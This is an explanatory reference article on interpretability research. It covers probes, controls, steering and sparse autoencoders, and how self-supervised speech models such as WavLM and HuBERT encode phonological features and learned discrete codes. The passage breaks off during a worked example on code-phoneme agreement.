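# Symbol-like representations of speech, identity and political preference inside neural networks

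## What a symbol inside a neural network would be, and how researchers look for one

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. As it runs, it represents its input as lists of numbers. A symbol-like representation is a pattern in those numbers that acts as a label for one thing, such as the sound "b", a particular person or a political party, and continues to do so when the recording, photograph or sentence changes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, have reported such patterns for speech sounds, people's identities and political preference. How much these reports establish depends on how one defines a symbol and how one looks for it.

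### Units, layers and activations

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the long-standing basic design of neural networks, in which units that imitate neurons feed into one another through weighted links. Each unit's value depends on the weighted sum of its inputs. If two units with values 2 and 3 feed a third through links of weight 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. Many networks turn negative sums into zero, which would give the third unit a value of 0.

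The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Nobody decides what any unit will stand for, so researchers have to investigate that after training.

Units are arranged in layers. The input (pixels, slices of sound, pieces of words) enters at the first layer, each layer computes its values from the one before, and the last layer gives the output. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input, and each unit supplies one number. If a layer has two units, its activation is a point on graph paper. If it has 768, a common size for a small language model, the activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, where the same geometry applies. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and activations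 can lie different distances along it. A subspace is the set of all activations that can be made by scaling and adding a few directions.

### A token and a point in space

Grammar, logic and computer code all use symbols. The letter "b", for example, is the same letter wherever it occurs, can be copied without loss, and has nothing halfway between it and "p". Points in a continuous space do not naturally have these properties, since there is always another point close by. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by showing one sentence as both a tree of words and a list of decimals from a network. The two look nothing alike, yet systems built on such lists are the best available at language and code.

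Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, a theoretical paper about the brain, draws the same contrast in terms of what each format does well. Continuous representations allow interpolation, so an animal that has seen predators run at 10 and 20 kilometres an hour can infer how one will move at 15, and any error is a matter of degree. Discrete tokens do not depend on current sensory input, so they can be combined in new ways, though some of those combinations may be wrong. Yang calls these idealized contrasts and does not claim a sharp dichotomy. Nerve impulses are all-or-nothing, but Yang does not take this to make the brain's representations discrete, because the information lies in graded firing rates and the impulses are a detail of implementation.

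Conversely, if the activations for every "b" fall into one tight cluster and those for every "p" into another, with almost nothing in between, then for practical purposes the network has two tokens, even though it stores them as decimals. Researchers have to test whether a given network does this, and it may do so only partly.

### Five tests

The checklist below is this reference's own, though each of its items has a history elsewhere.

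| Test | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Values fall into separate classes | As a synthetic sound moves from "b" to "p" in equal steps, the activation barely changes, then jumps |
| Invariance | The response is the same across speakers, pictures, wordings and contexts | A child's "b" and an old man's "b" produce the same pattern |
| Separability | The property can change while other properties stay put | "B" becomes "p" and the speaker's voice remains the same |
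| Binding | The item combines with roles | "Cats" as the chaser differs from "cats" as the chased |
| Causal use | The network relies on the pattern | Replacing the "b" pattern with the "p" pattern turns a transcript of "bat" into "pat" |

Discreteness and invariance come from neuroscience and research on perception. Yang, for instance, predicts that graded similarity in brain activity measurably collapses into a small number of categories. Separability comes from machine learning, where researchers have long tried to build disentangled representations, in which factors such as age and head angle occupy separate units or subspaces.

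Binding is an old problem in cognitive science, and Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, attribute the weak generalization of the networks of their time to it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that encodes a sentence by adding up one vector per word. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get identical encodings. The encoding also has to record who fills which role, and one proposal for doing this is tensor product representations, which multiply a vector for the item by a vector for the role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this kind of structure central to their case against neural networks as models of the mind.

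The demand for causal use comes from philosophy. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding counts a pattern as a representation only if the system uses the information in it to perform its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions: the activations correlate with the property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* disputes the need for the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. The five tests don't require it either. However, an experimenter who plants a "p" pattern while the network processes a "b" still creates a misrepresentation, and if the output changes to match, the network was using the pattern.

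A representation can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose a network represents loudness on a smooth scale that is the same for every speaker, and its output depends on that scale. The representation would be invariant and causally used, but not discrete.

### The linear probe

The most common tool for finding a property inside a network is the linear probe, a simple model that researchers train to predict a label from the network's activations while the network stays fixed. The probe multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a prediction, such as a probability. This is written g(w·h + c), where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, c the constant and g the function that converts the total.

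Take an invented speech network with a layer of only two units, and six recordings:

| Recording | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b", quiet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "b", medium | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "b", loud | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| "p", quiet | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| "p", medium | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| "p", loud | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Neither unit alone separates the two sounds. Unit 1 is higher for the loud "p" (4) than for the quiet "b" (3), and unit 2 is higher for the loud "b" (5) than for the quiet "p" (3). A probe with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0 subtracts unit 2 from unit 1. It classifies all six examples correctly, because the difference is positive for every "b" and negative for every "p". The usual conversion turns a total of 2 into a probability of 0.88 that the sound is "b", and a total of −2 into 0.12. The weights define a direction, (1, −1), and how far an activation lies along it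 measures how "b"-like the sound is. Moving an activation along the other diagonal, (1, 1), changes the loudness but not the difference, which is a simple example of separability.

Researchers then test the probe on recordings left out of its training. If it labels 90 of 100 correctly where guessing would get 50, the layer contains information about the sound in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This result covers little of the checklist. A probe with two labels sorts everything into two classes even if the activations vary smoothly, so its accuracy is not evidence of discreteness. It is evidence of invariance only if the new recordings come from speakers, rooms or words absent from the training set.

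A low score does not prove that the information is absent either, because the network may encode it under a different description from the one researchers tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers.

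*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether information is present in a system's internal state, useful for the system's goals, in a usable format, and actually used by the system. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a linear decoder can extract it only after much further processing. A rat in a maze might have an easily decodable record of the texture of the walls but not use it to search for food. A linear probe can show that information is in a usable format, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

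### How a probe can mislead, and the controls

One danger is that the probe has learned the task by itself. A linear probe on 768 units has 769 adjustable numbers, and with fewer training examples than that it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on fresh examples catches the crudest cases, but not a probe that has memorized which label each word tends to carry.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the standard check on probes. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "dog" had the same meaningless label. A probe can solve that task only by memorizing words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a nonlinear probe,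 itself a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The gap between real and control accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

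This is the main reason researchers prefer linear probes, although their 71 percent accuracy on random labels shows that they memorize too. The control is also imperfect, because its score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the network had random weights. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that the control suits properties of single words and is hard to apply to whole sentences. Belinkov also describes a cruder but more widely applicable comparison, which is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe can recover a good deal even from random features, so only the accuracy above that level comes from what the network learned.

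Researchers now choose how to shuffle the labels based on the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that had to separate activations that lead to success from those that fail, using activations from successive points in a language model's written-out reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning an activation lies. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

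A probe can also find information that is present in the network but that the network doesn't use. In the two-unit example, suppose the next layer receives only the sum of the two units. Everything downstream then depends only on loudness. The probe still separates "b" from "p" without a mistake, but the distinction has no effect on what the network does. Real networks can behave like this. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers built training sets where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so that tracking the property would not help the network. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as a general problem with probing, which relies on what activity correlates with, when what matters is the role of that activity in the system.

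### Interventions and steering

To test whether a network uses a distinction, researchers change an activation while the network runs and watch the output. The simplest change is to delete the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction, using h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w. In the example, this moves both the quiet "b" at (3, 1) and the quiet "p" at (1, 3) to (2, 2), so they can no longer be told apart. A collapse in performance suggests that the network needed the distinction, and no change suggests that it didn't.

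*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows in a layer of realistic size. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the fact from the second copy with no loss of accuracy. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest in a string, deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, one network lost close to a third of its performance after the deletion even though the information was still there, so the drop measured how fragile the network was to that particular deletion.

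Jiang's remedy is to keep fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they find until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. By this test, representations that had seemed to have no effect turned out to account for most of the models' performance on the task. In two pretrained models, deleting all the directions the probes found reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting as many random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy of the information could survive.

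Replacement is often more informative than deletion. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, copy the relevant part of its activation, and paste it into a run on another input. In steering, they add a direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With v = (−1, 1) and α = 2, the quiet "b" at (3, 1) moves to (1, 3), the activation of the quiet "p". If the network then outputs "p", researchers have evidence that the direction affects the output, which a probe score cannot provide.

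The steering direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations of two groups, and the two methods can give different directions. In the example, the average "p" minus the average "b" is about (−2.33, 1) rather than (−1, 1), because the "b" recordings were louder. Steering with it would make the sound more "p"-like but also quieter. A study that checked only whether the output changed to "p" would miss the change in loudness, which is a failure of separability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a direction found on one kind of input may not work on another, and that an intervention can succeed through pathways the network does not normally use. They treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

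### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Probes, deletion and steering all assume that a property corresponds to a direction. In its general form, this assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early observation behind it was that, in word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Under the hypothesis, an activation is approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, whose representations form a region in the space because they all score high on directions such as furriness and pointy ears.

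Lee and colleagues separate a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong claim has clear counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, which suits a repeating sequence, and numbers on a spiral. The weak claim has plenty of support, from sentiment to the latitude and longitude of places, but it is close to unfalsifiable because a defender can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Results also depend on the dataset. One set of word vectors solved 75 percent of analogies on one test and under 30 percent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether it is about how a representation forms or how the network uses it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering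 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes similarly that the strong claim is almost certainly false for current language models, and that directions are a fair approximation for some features over a useful range.

Even for a single feature, an accurate probe does not guarantee a consistent direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linear separability, where a linear boundary divides the classes, from the stricter condition that changing one value into another always moves the activation along the same line. A network could separate pictures of two objects from pictures of three, yet its activation could move in one direction when two apples become three and in another when two chairs become three. The stricter condition is the one that matters for a symbol, because it amounts to invariance under change. But a feature that fully meets this condition may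 still fail the test of discreteness, because a direction is a graded scale.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher already has labels for. Inspecting units one by one is also difficult, because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if a linear readout must be able to recover every feature.

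Sparse autoencoders try to undo the packing without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A dictionary eight times the size of a 768-unit layer has 6,144 features. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and infer what it stands for. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues recount, a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its value made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

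Features of this kind look more like symbols than directions do, since each is off most of the time and has a single apparent meaning. This is partly a product of the method, because the penalty forces values to zero whether or not the network makes a sharp distinction. Barez and colleagues list further problems. A feature for words that start with S may stay at zero on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" covers part of its direction, so the tool itself can introduce a failure of invariance. In a poorly tuned dictionary, 10 to 50 percent of the features can be dead, meaning that they almost never activate. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, although broader clusters of meaning are more stable. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a feature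 removes the concept from the output, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it changes anything else.

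## Speech sounds as directions in self-supervised speech models

Linguists describe speech sounds with a short list of properties, which researchers can look for inside a speech model. A phone is a speech sound as someone produces it, and linguists write it in square brackets. A phoneme is an abstract category of sounds that distinguishes words in a particular language. The "p" in "pin" has a puff of air that the "p" in "spin" lacks, so the two are different phones but the same English phoneme.

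Linguists call the properties phonological features. Voicing is the vibration of the vocal folds. Place of articulation is the point where the speaker blocks or narrows the flow of air. Four consonants show how the two combine:

| | Voiced | Voiceless |
|---|---|---|
| Both lips | [b] | [p] |
| Tongue tip on the ridge behind the teeth | [d] | [t] |

A self-supervised speech model trains on unlabelled audio, without such descriptions, by predicting stretches of the recording that the training procedure has hidden. Three widely used models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, share a design in which a first network turns the sound wave into a series of frames, one every 20 milliseconds, and 24 further layers (in the large versions) combine information across frames. They differ mainly in the training task. Wav2vec 2.0 picks the correct content of a hidden stretch from a set of alternatives, while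 HuBERT and WavLM predict cluster labels that an algorithm assigned to the audio beforehand. WavLM also trains on noisy speech, and its training data include spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks. All three models trained only on English.

### Adding and subtracting sounds

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]*, asked whether these models represent phonological features as directions. Their idea carries the "king" and "queen" arithmetic of word vectors over to speech. If voicing is a direction, the step from [t] to [d] should be about the same as the step from [p] to [b]. With r for the activation of a phone, this gives:

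r(b) ≈ r(p) + (r(d) − r(t))

In an invented layer with two units, [t] is (1, 5), [d] is (4, 5) and [p] is (1, 2). Subtracting [t] from [d] gives the voicing step, (3, 0). Adding that to [p] gives (4, 2) as the predicted [b]. If a real recording of [b] has the activation (5, 2), the prediction is close but not exact. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine similarity to the real [b] is 0.997 for the prediction and 0.75 for [p]. Adding the change in place of articulation, [p] − [t] = (0, −3), to [d] also gives (4, 2).

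To test this at scale, Choi and colleagues used PanPhon, a database that describes each phone by 21 features. They used it to find every set of four phones in which the first differs from the second exactly as the third differs from the fourth. TIMIT, a collection of read sentences from 630 English speakers, yielded 236 of these quadruplets. VoxAngeles, which covers 95 languages other than English, yielded 468, and 68 percent of those contain at least one phone that English lacks. Together, the quadruplets cover 19 of the 21 features.

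For each quadruplet, Choi and colleagues repeatedly drew random recordings of the four phones and averaged each phone's activation over its duration. They then computed the cosine similarity between the first phone's actual activation and the one predicted from the other three. A quadruplet counts as a success if its average similarity falls between two baselines, the similarity between two recordings of the same phone and the similarity between that phone and a random different one.

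| Representation | Success on TIMIT | Success on VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are standard summaries of a sound's frequencies and involve no learning. On TIMIT, HuBERT and WavLM did best at their last layer and wav2vec 2.0 at a middle one.

WavLM's result is the most impressive because its success rate did not fall on VoxAngeles, even though it had not trained on any of the languages there. HuBERT's success rate fell by half. An English-only model can therefore learn phonological directions that extend to unfamiliar sounds, but training on English speech does not guarantee this. The models differ in both training data and training task, and Choi and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the difference in results.

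### How demanding the criterion is

The success criterion is fairly lenient. Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 between two recordings of [b] and 0.4 between [b] and a random other phone. A prediction whose similarity to [b] is 0.45 then passes, as does one at 0.75. The random other phones include vowels and hissing sounds, which are very unlike [b], whereas the prediction is built from [p], [d] and [t], which all resemble it. The criterion doesn't test whether the prediction is closer to [b] than [p] or [d] is.

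In their main comparison, Choi and colleagues processed whole recordings and then selected the frames that belong to each phone. In a control, they cut the audio into separate phones first, and MFCC's success rate rose from 19 to 67 percent on TIMIT and to 50 percent on VoxAngeles. Those rates are higher than wav2vec 2.0's on both datasets and higher than HuBERT's on VoxAngeles, even though MFCC is not a learned representation. MFCC similarities are all close to 1, so its margins are much smaller than WavLM's, but the success rate does not measure the size of a margin.

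The paper's second check compares the steps directly, testing for example whether [d] − [t] points the same way as [b] − [p]. This is closer to the condition that *Do vision models know that three is three?* sets for a consistent direction. The learned models again did better than the unlearned summaries, but their scores peaked in the middle layers, not the last. The check could use only 36 quadruplets from TIMIT and 112 from VoxAngeles.

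The voicing vector also depends on which pair of sounds is used to compute it. Choi and colleagues computed a general vector for each feature by averaging over many phones with and without it, then compared that with the vector from a single pair such as [b] and [p]. The cosine similarity was only around 0.5 on TIMIT, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Each phone had hundreds of recordings, so random variation cannot explain the gap. Choi and colleagues suggest it arises because the two sounds in a pair often differ in more than one feature. The equation in the paper's title is therefore a loose approximation, and averaging over many consonants gives a more dependable voicing direction.

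A harder task gives better evidence for these averaged directions. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how far each WavLM frame lies along each feature's direction, then chose the phone in PanPhon with the best-matching features. The correct phone has to match better than every other phone in the inventory, not just better than an average one. Given the true start and end of each phone in VoxAngeles, the error was 6.4 for phones that also occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that don't, on a scale that gives partial credit for getting some features right. The method can identify a phone it has no examples of because that phone's features also occur in phones it does have examples of.

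The method also needs very little labelled speech. Accuracy hardly changed when Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the labelled data from three hours to 18 utterances, less than a minute of audio. When the method had to find the phone boundaries itself, its error was 22.9 on TIMIT and 24.3 on VoxAngeles. A WavLM model fully retrained on TIMIT for phone recognition had errors of 7.2 and 22.4. On two further multilingual collections, the directions gave errors of 27.3 and 35.0, and the retrained model 20.8 and 22.7. The directions are less accurate than the retrained model, especially in English, but their error grows much less in other languages. In terms of the five tests, this is evidence of considerable but incomplete invariance across languages, at least for WavLM.

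### Turning a feature up and down

The second experiment in the February paper uses steering. Choi and colleagues took a feature's averaged vector, scaled it by a strength λ from −5 to 5, and added it to WavLM's last-layer activation in every frame of a chosen phone. To hear the effect, they trained a vocoder, a separate network that generates audio from WavLM's activations. They then altered and resynthesised 3,000 utterances per feature and measured the results.

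They did this for eight features, four of vowels and four of consonants, each with a physical measurement that should rise or fall with it. Voicing, for example, adds energy at low frequencies, so the average frequency of the sound should drop. All eight measurements moved gradually in the predicted direction. Adding more of the voicing vector to a [b] made the voicing start earlier, until it continued throughout the time the lips were closed. Subtracting the vector delayed the voicing. Adding the rounding vector to [i], the vowel of "see", lowered the vowel's resonances as rounding the lips would, although English has no such rounded vowel. The effect levelled off in a few cases, such as consonants that were already voiced, which presumably have little room to become more so.

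These gradual changes are evidence against discrete features. If WavLM stored voicing as a two-way switch, we would expect the sound to stay a [p] over a range of λ and then flip to [b]. Choi and colleagues conclude that the features are continuous directions as well as categories. However, their experiment artificially sets activations to intermediate values, and a vocoder that responds smoothly to its input will usually turn those into intermediate sounds. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary speech ever produces such activations in WavLM.

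*Sylber* (2024), which introduces a syllable-based speech model of the same name, tests how models' activations change as one consonant gradually becomes another. It used 52 pairs of rhyming words, such as "down" and "town", and synthesised 51 evenly spaced steps from one word to the other. It then compared the activation at each step with those for the two ends. A score of 0 means that the activation switches abruptly from one word to the other, and 0.25 means that it drifts steadily across. Human listeners tend to hear an abrupt switch in such series of consonants. The large versions of WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT scored 0.140, 0.143 and 0.170, against 0.196 for a mel spectrogram. Self-supervised training therefore sharpens the boundary between two consonants somewhat, but these three models are still nearer to a steady drift than to a switch. The Sylber model scored 0.112.

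The case for separability is better, but it has limits. The directions for vowel features are almost at right angles to those for consonant features, so changing one kind has little effect on the other. Within each kind, the directions overlap. The vectors for nasality, voicing and sonority (roughly, how freely the air flows) have cosine similarities above 0.5 with one another in at least some comparisons, and those for high and low vowels point in nearly opposite directions. If two vectors have a similarity of 0.5, every step along one is also half a step along the other. The overlap reflects speech itself, since nasal sounds such as [m] are almost always voiced. But adding nasality with these vectors also adds some voicing. Choi and colleagues mostly checked each feature with one measurement, so they could have missed such side effects.

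The vectors change the vocoder's output in the right way, which shows that another network can use WavLM's phonological directions. The vocoder alone does not explain this effect. When Choi and colleagues ran the same procedure on MFCCs, the vectors had almost no systematic effect on the sound, and resynthesis without any change left the measurements nearly untouched. But the experiment does not show that WavLM itself uses the directions to predict hidden audio, because Choi and colleagues changed only the last layer's output, after WavLM had finished processing context. Testing that would require altering an earlier layer and checking whether WavLM's predictions change to match. They also tried only one type of vocoder, and they note that some of the behaviour may be specific to it.

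### How one frame keeps neighbouring sounds apart

A word depends on the order of its phones as well as on which phones it contains. If a frame's activation were just the sum of the voicing of the current phone and the previous one, a voiced phone after a voiceless one would give the same total as a voiceless phone after a voiced one. Adding word vectors likewise gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same sum. One solution is to give each position its own direction. If voicing in the current phone is (1, 0) and voicing in the previous phone is (0, 1), a voiced phone after a voiceless one gives (1, 0), and the reverse order gives (0, 1).

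Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found an arrangement of this kind in a follow-up from March, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*. They took only the central frame of each phone, which supported the phone arithmetic about as well as an average over the whole phone, and often better. Then they sorted these frames by the properties of the neighbouring phones. The average frame for phones that follow a voiced phone, minus the average frame for phones that follow a voiceless one, gives a "previous phone is voiced" vector. They computed these vectors for eight features and five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead.

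Vectors for different positions were approximately at right angles, but within each position the features were related to one another in much the same way as in the current phone. For instance, high and low vowels were opposites in every position. In effect, the model has several copies of the same feature system, one per position, in separate subspaces. The vectors are shorter for more distant phones, so a frame carries most information about its own phone, less about the immediate neighbours and little about the phones beyond them. The pattern held across all three models and their layers, though the detailed analysis used WavLM.

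These positions are relative to phones rather than fixed spans of time. When a voiced phone follows a voiceless one, the "next phone is voiced" vector is strong before the boundary and the "current phone is voiced" vector is strong after it. On average, their strengths crossed at the frame where human annotators had marked the boundary. A fixed time window would not produce this, because phones vary in length.

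This is a simple form of binding, in which a feature combines with a position. It probably arises from the training task, since the phones on either side of a hidden stretch help to predict what it contains. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports a different solution in a network that repeats words, which marks a phoneme's position by shrinking and rotating the phoneme's vector, without using separate subspaces.

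However, the March paper only measures activations. Nobody has yet overwritten the "previous phone" part of a frame to see whether the model's predictions change to match. A model may also record a phone's neighbours without taking them into account as a listener would. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) examines how neighbouring tones affect a model's representation of a tone, and advises caution before concluding that self-supervised training is enough for models to integrate phonological context. Models may need training with labels to integrate some kinds of context.

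### When phonetic structure appears in training

The three models above are fully trained. Several groups have instead tested copies of a model saved during training, to find out whether the structure is learned and in what order it forms.

In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace in wav2vec 2.0 where the distance between two vowels matches the number of articulatory features on which they differ. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if both ranked the vowel pairs in the same order, reached 0.75 in the trained model, compared with 0.2 in an untrained copy. When projected onto two dimensions, the vowels roughly matched phoneticians' vowel chart, with tongue height on one axis and front-to-back tongue position on the other. Models trained on French,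 music or environmental sounds generally scored lower than models trained on English, so exposure to sound alone does not explain the result.

The vowel structure emerged after training on about a billion spoken words, counting repetitions, or around a hundred times what a child hears in the first year. Partial sensitivity to word meaning and then to sentence structure followed, each after roughly ten times as much speech as the stage before. The word-meaning result is doubtful because the models trained on music and environmental sounds scored about as well on it, probably from acoustic similarities between related words. The test sentences were also synthetic speech, so the study provides little evidence about invariance across real speakers.

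De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found a similar but more detailed order in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and tracked nine kinds of structure. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models, the match with the signal's basic acoustics settled first. Phones, syllables and words then developed more or less together, which does not support a strict sequence in which a model finishes learning phones before it starts learning words. Parts of speech and sentence structure came last. The two studies are compatible, because Orhan and colleagues' word measure concerned meaning, while the word measures in the Dutch study included the sound of the word.

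HuBERT complicates the order further because it is trained in two rounds. A first model learns to predict clusters of MFCCs, then a second model, trained from scratch, learns to predict clusters of the first model's activations. De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the different levels of structure developed more in parallel in the second-round models.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on English and used probes throughout training to measure separately how well the models represent where a phone starts and which phone it is. After only 100 training steps, a probe could locate phone boundaries with a score of 0.65 to 0.68 out of 1, and 650,000 steps raised this only to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.79 for wav2vec 2.0. The score for phoneme identity rose from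 about 0.18 to 0.76 and 0.83 respectively. Phone boundaries are mostly abrupt changes in the sound, which a nearly untrained network preserves, whereas the network has to learn the categories. Alignment with phone boundaries is therefore weaker evidence of learned phonological structure than the feature directions are. Plosives, the class that includes the [b], [p], [d] and [t] of the original example, had the lowest final identity score in HuBERT, at 0.71, while nasals reached 0.82.

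The training target affects which layers hold this information. Phoneme identity was easiest to read at layer 5 of 12 in HuBERT's first training round and at layer 9 in its second, after the same number of training steps. Tanibata and colleagues attribute the shift to the change of target, since the rounds otherwise share the same objective. Differences in target may also help explain why the phone arithmetic worked best at the last layer of HuBERT and WavLM, which predict cluster labels, and in the middle of wav2vec 2.0, which does not.

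## Learned discrete codes for speech, and whether they are phonemes

Voicing and place of articulation vary smoothly in the activations of speech models, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also rely on discrete codes during training. The codes are discrete by construction because each is an entry in a fixed list, so a slice of sound can have code 17 or code 18 but nothing in between. It is less clear what the codes stand for, though the phonemes of the language are the obvious candidates.

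### Where the codes come from

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, built the codes into the network. A set of weights converts the first layers' output for each frame into 640 scores, 320 for each of two lists called codebooks. The highest-scoring entries from the two codebooks together form the code for that frame. Because this choice is all-or-nothing, it gives the training algorithm no information about how a small change in the weights would affect the error. The network therefore uses the Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and adjusts the weights as if the choice had been a matter of degree.

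About half of the recording's frames are then hidden, and the later layers learn to predict the code for each hidden frame. They choose between the right code and 100 others taken from other hidden frames of the same recording. The training objective also rewards equal use of all the entries.

The later layers never receive the codes as input. When Baevski and colleagues fed them the codes in a smaller experiment, the word error rate rose from 8.0 to 12.2 percent. When they kept the inputs continuous but also used continuous targets instead of the codes, it rose only to 8.6 percent. They explain that continuous targets contain details of the speaker and the background noise, which make it easier for the network to find the right answer without learning much about speech. The codes therefore affect what the network learns, but the trained network does not compute with them, which counts against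 them on the test of causal use.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) gets its codes from outside the network, using k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns every frame to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats. The first round of training used 100 clusters of MFCCs, and the second used 500 clusters of activations from the sixth layer of the model trained in the first round. Engineers who want to feed speech to a language model often produce codes in the same way, by clustering the activations of a trained speech model.

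English has roughly 40 phonemes, far fewer than HuBERT's 500 clusters or the 102,400 pairs (320 × 320) that wav2vec 2.0's two codebooks allow. The models' designers chose these numbers, so the surplus is not evidence about speech. The codes could still be phonemic if each phoneme had several codes, as long as no code was shared between phonemes. A lookup table could then convert codes into phonemes.

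### Measuring the agreement

Suppose that an invented model assigns three codes to 24 frames of speech:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [b] | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| [p] | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

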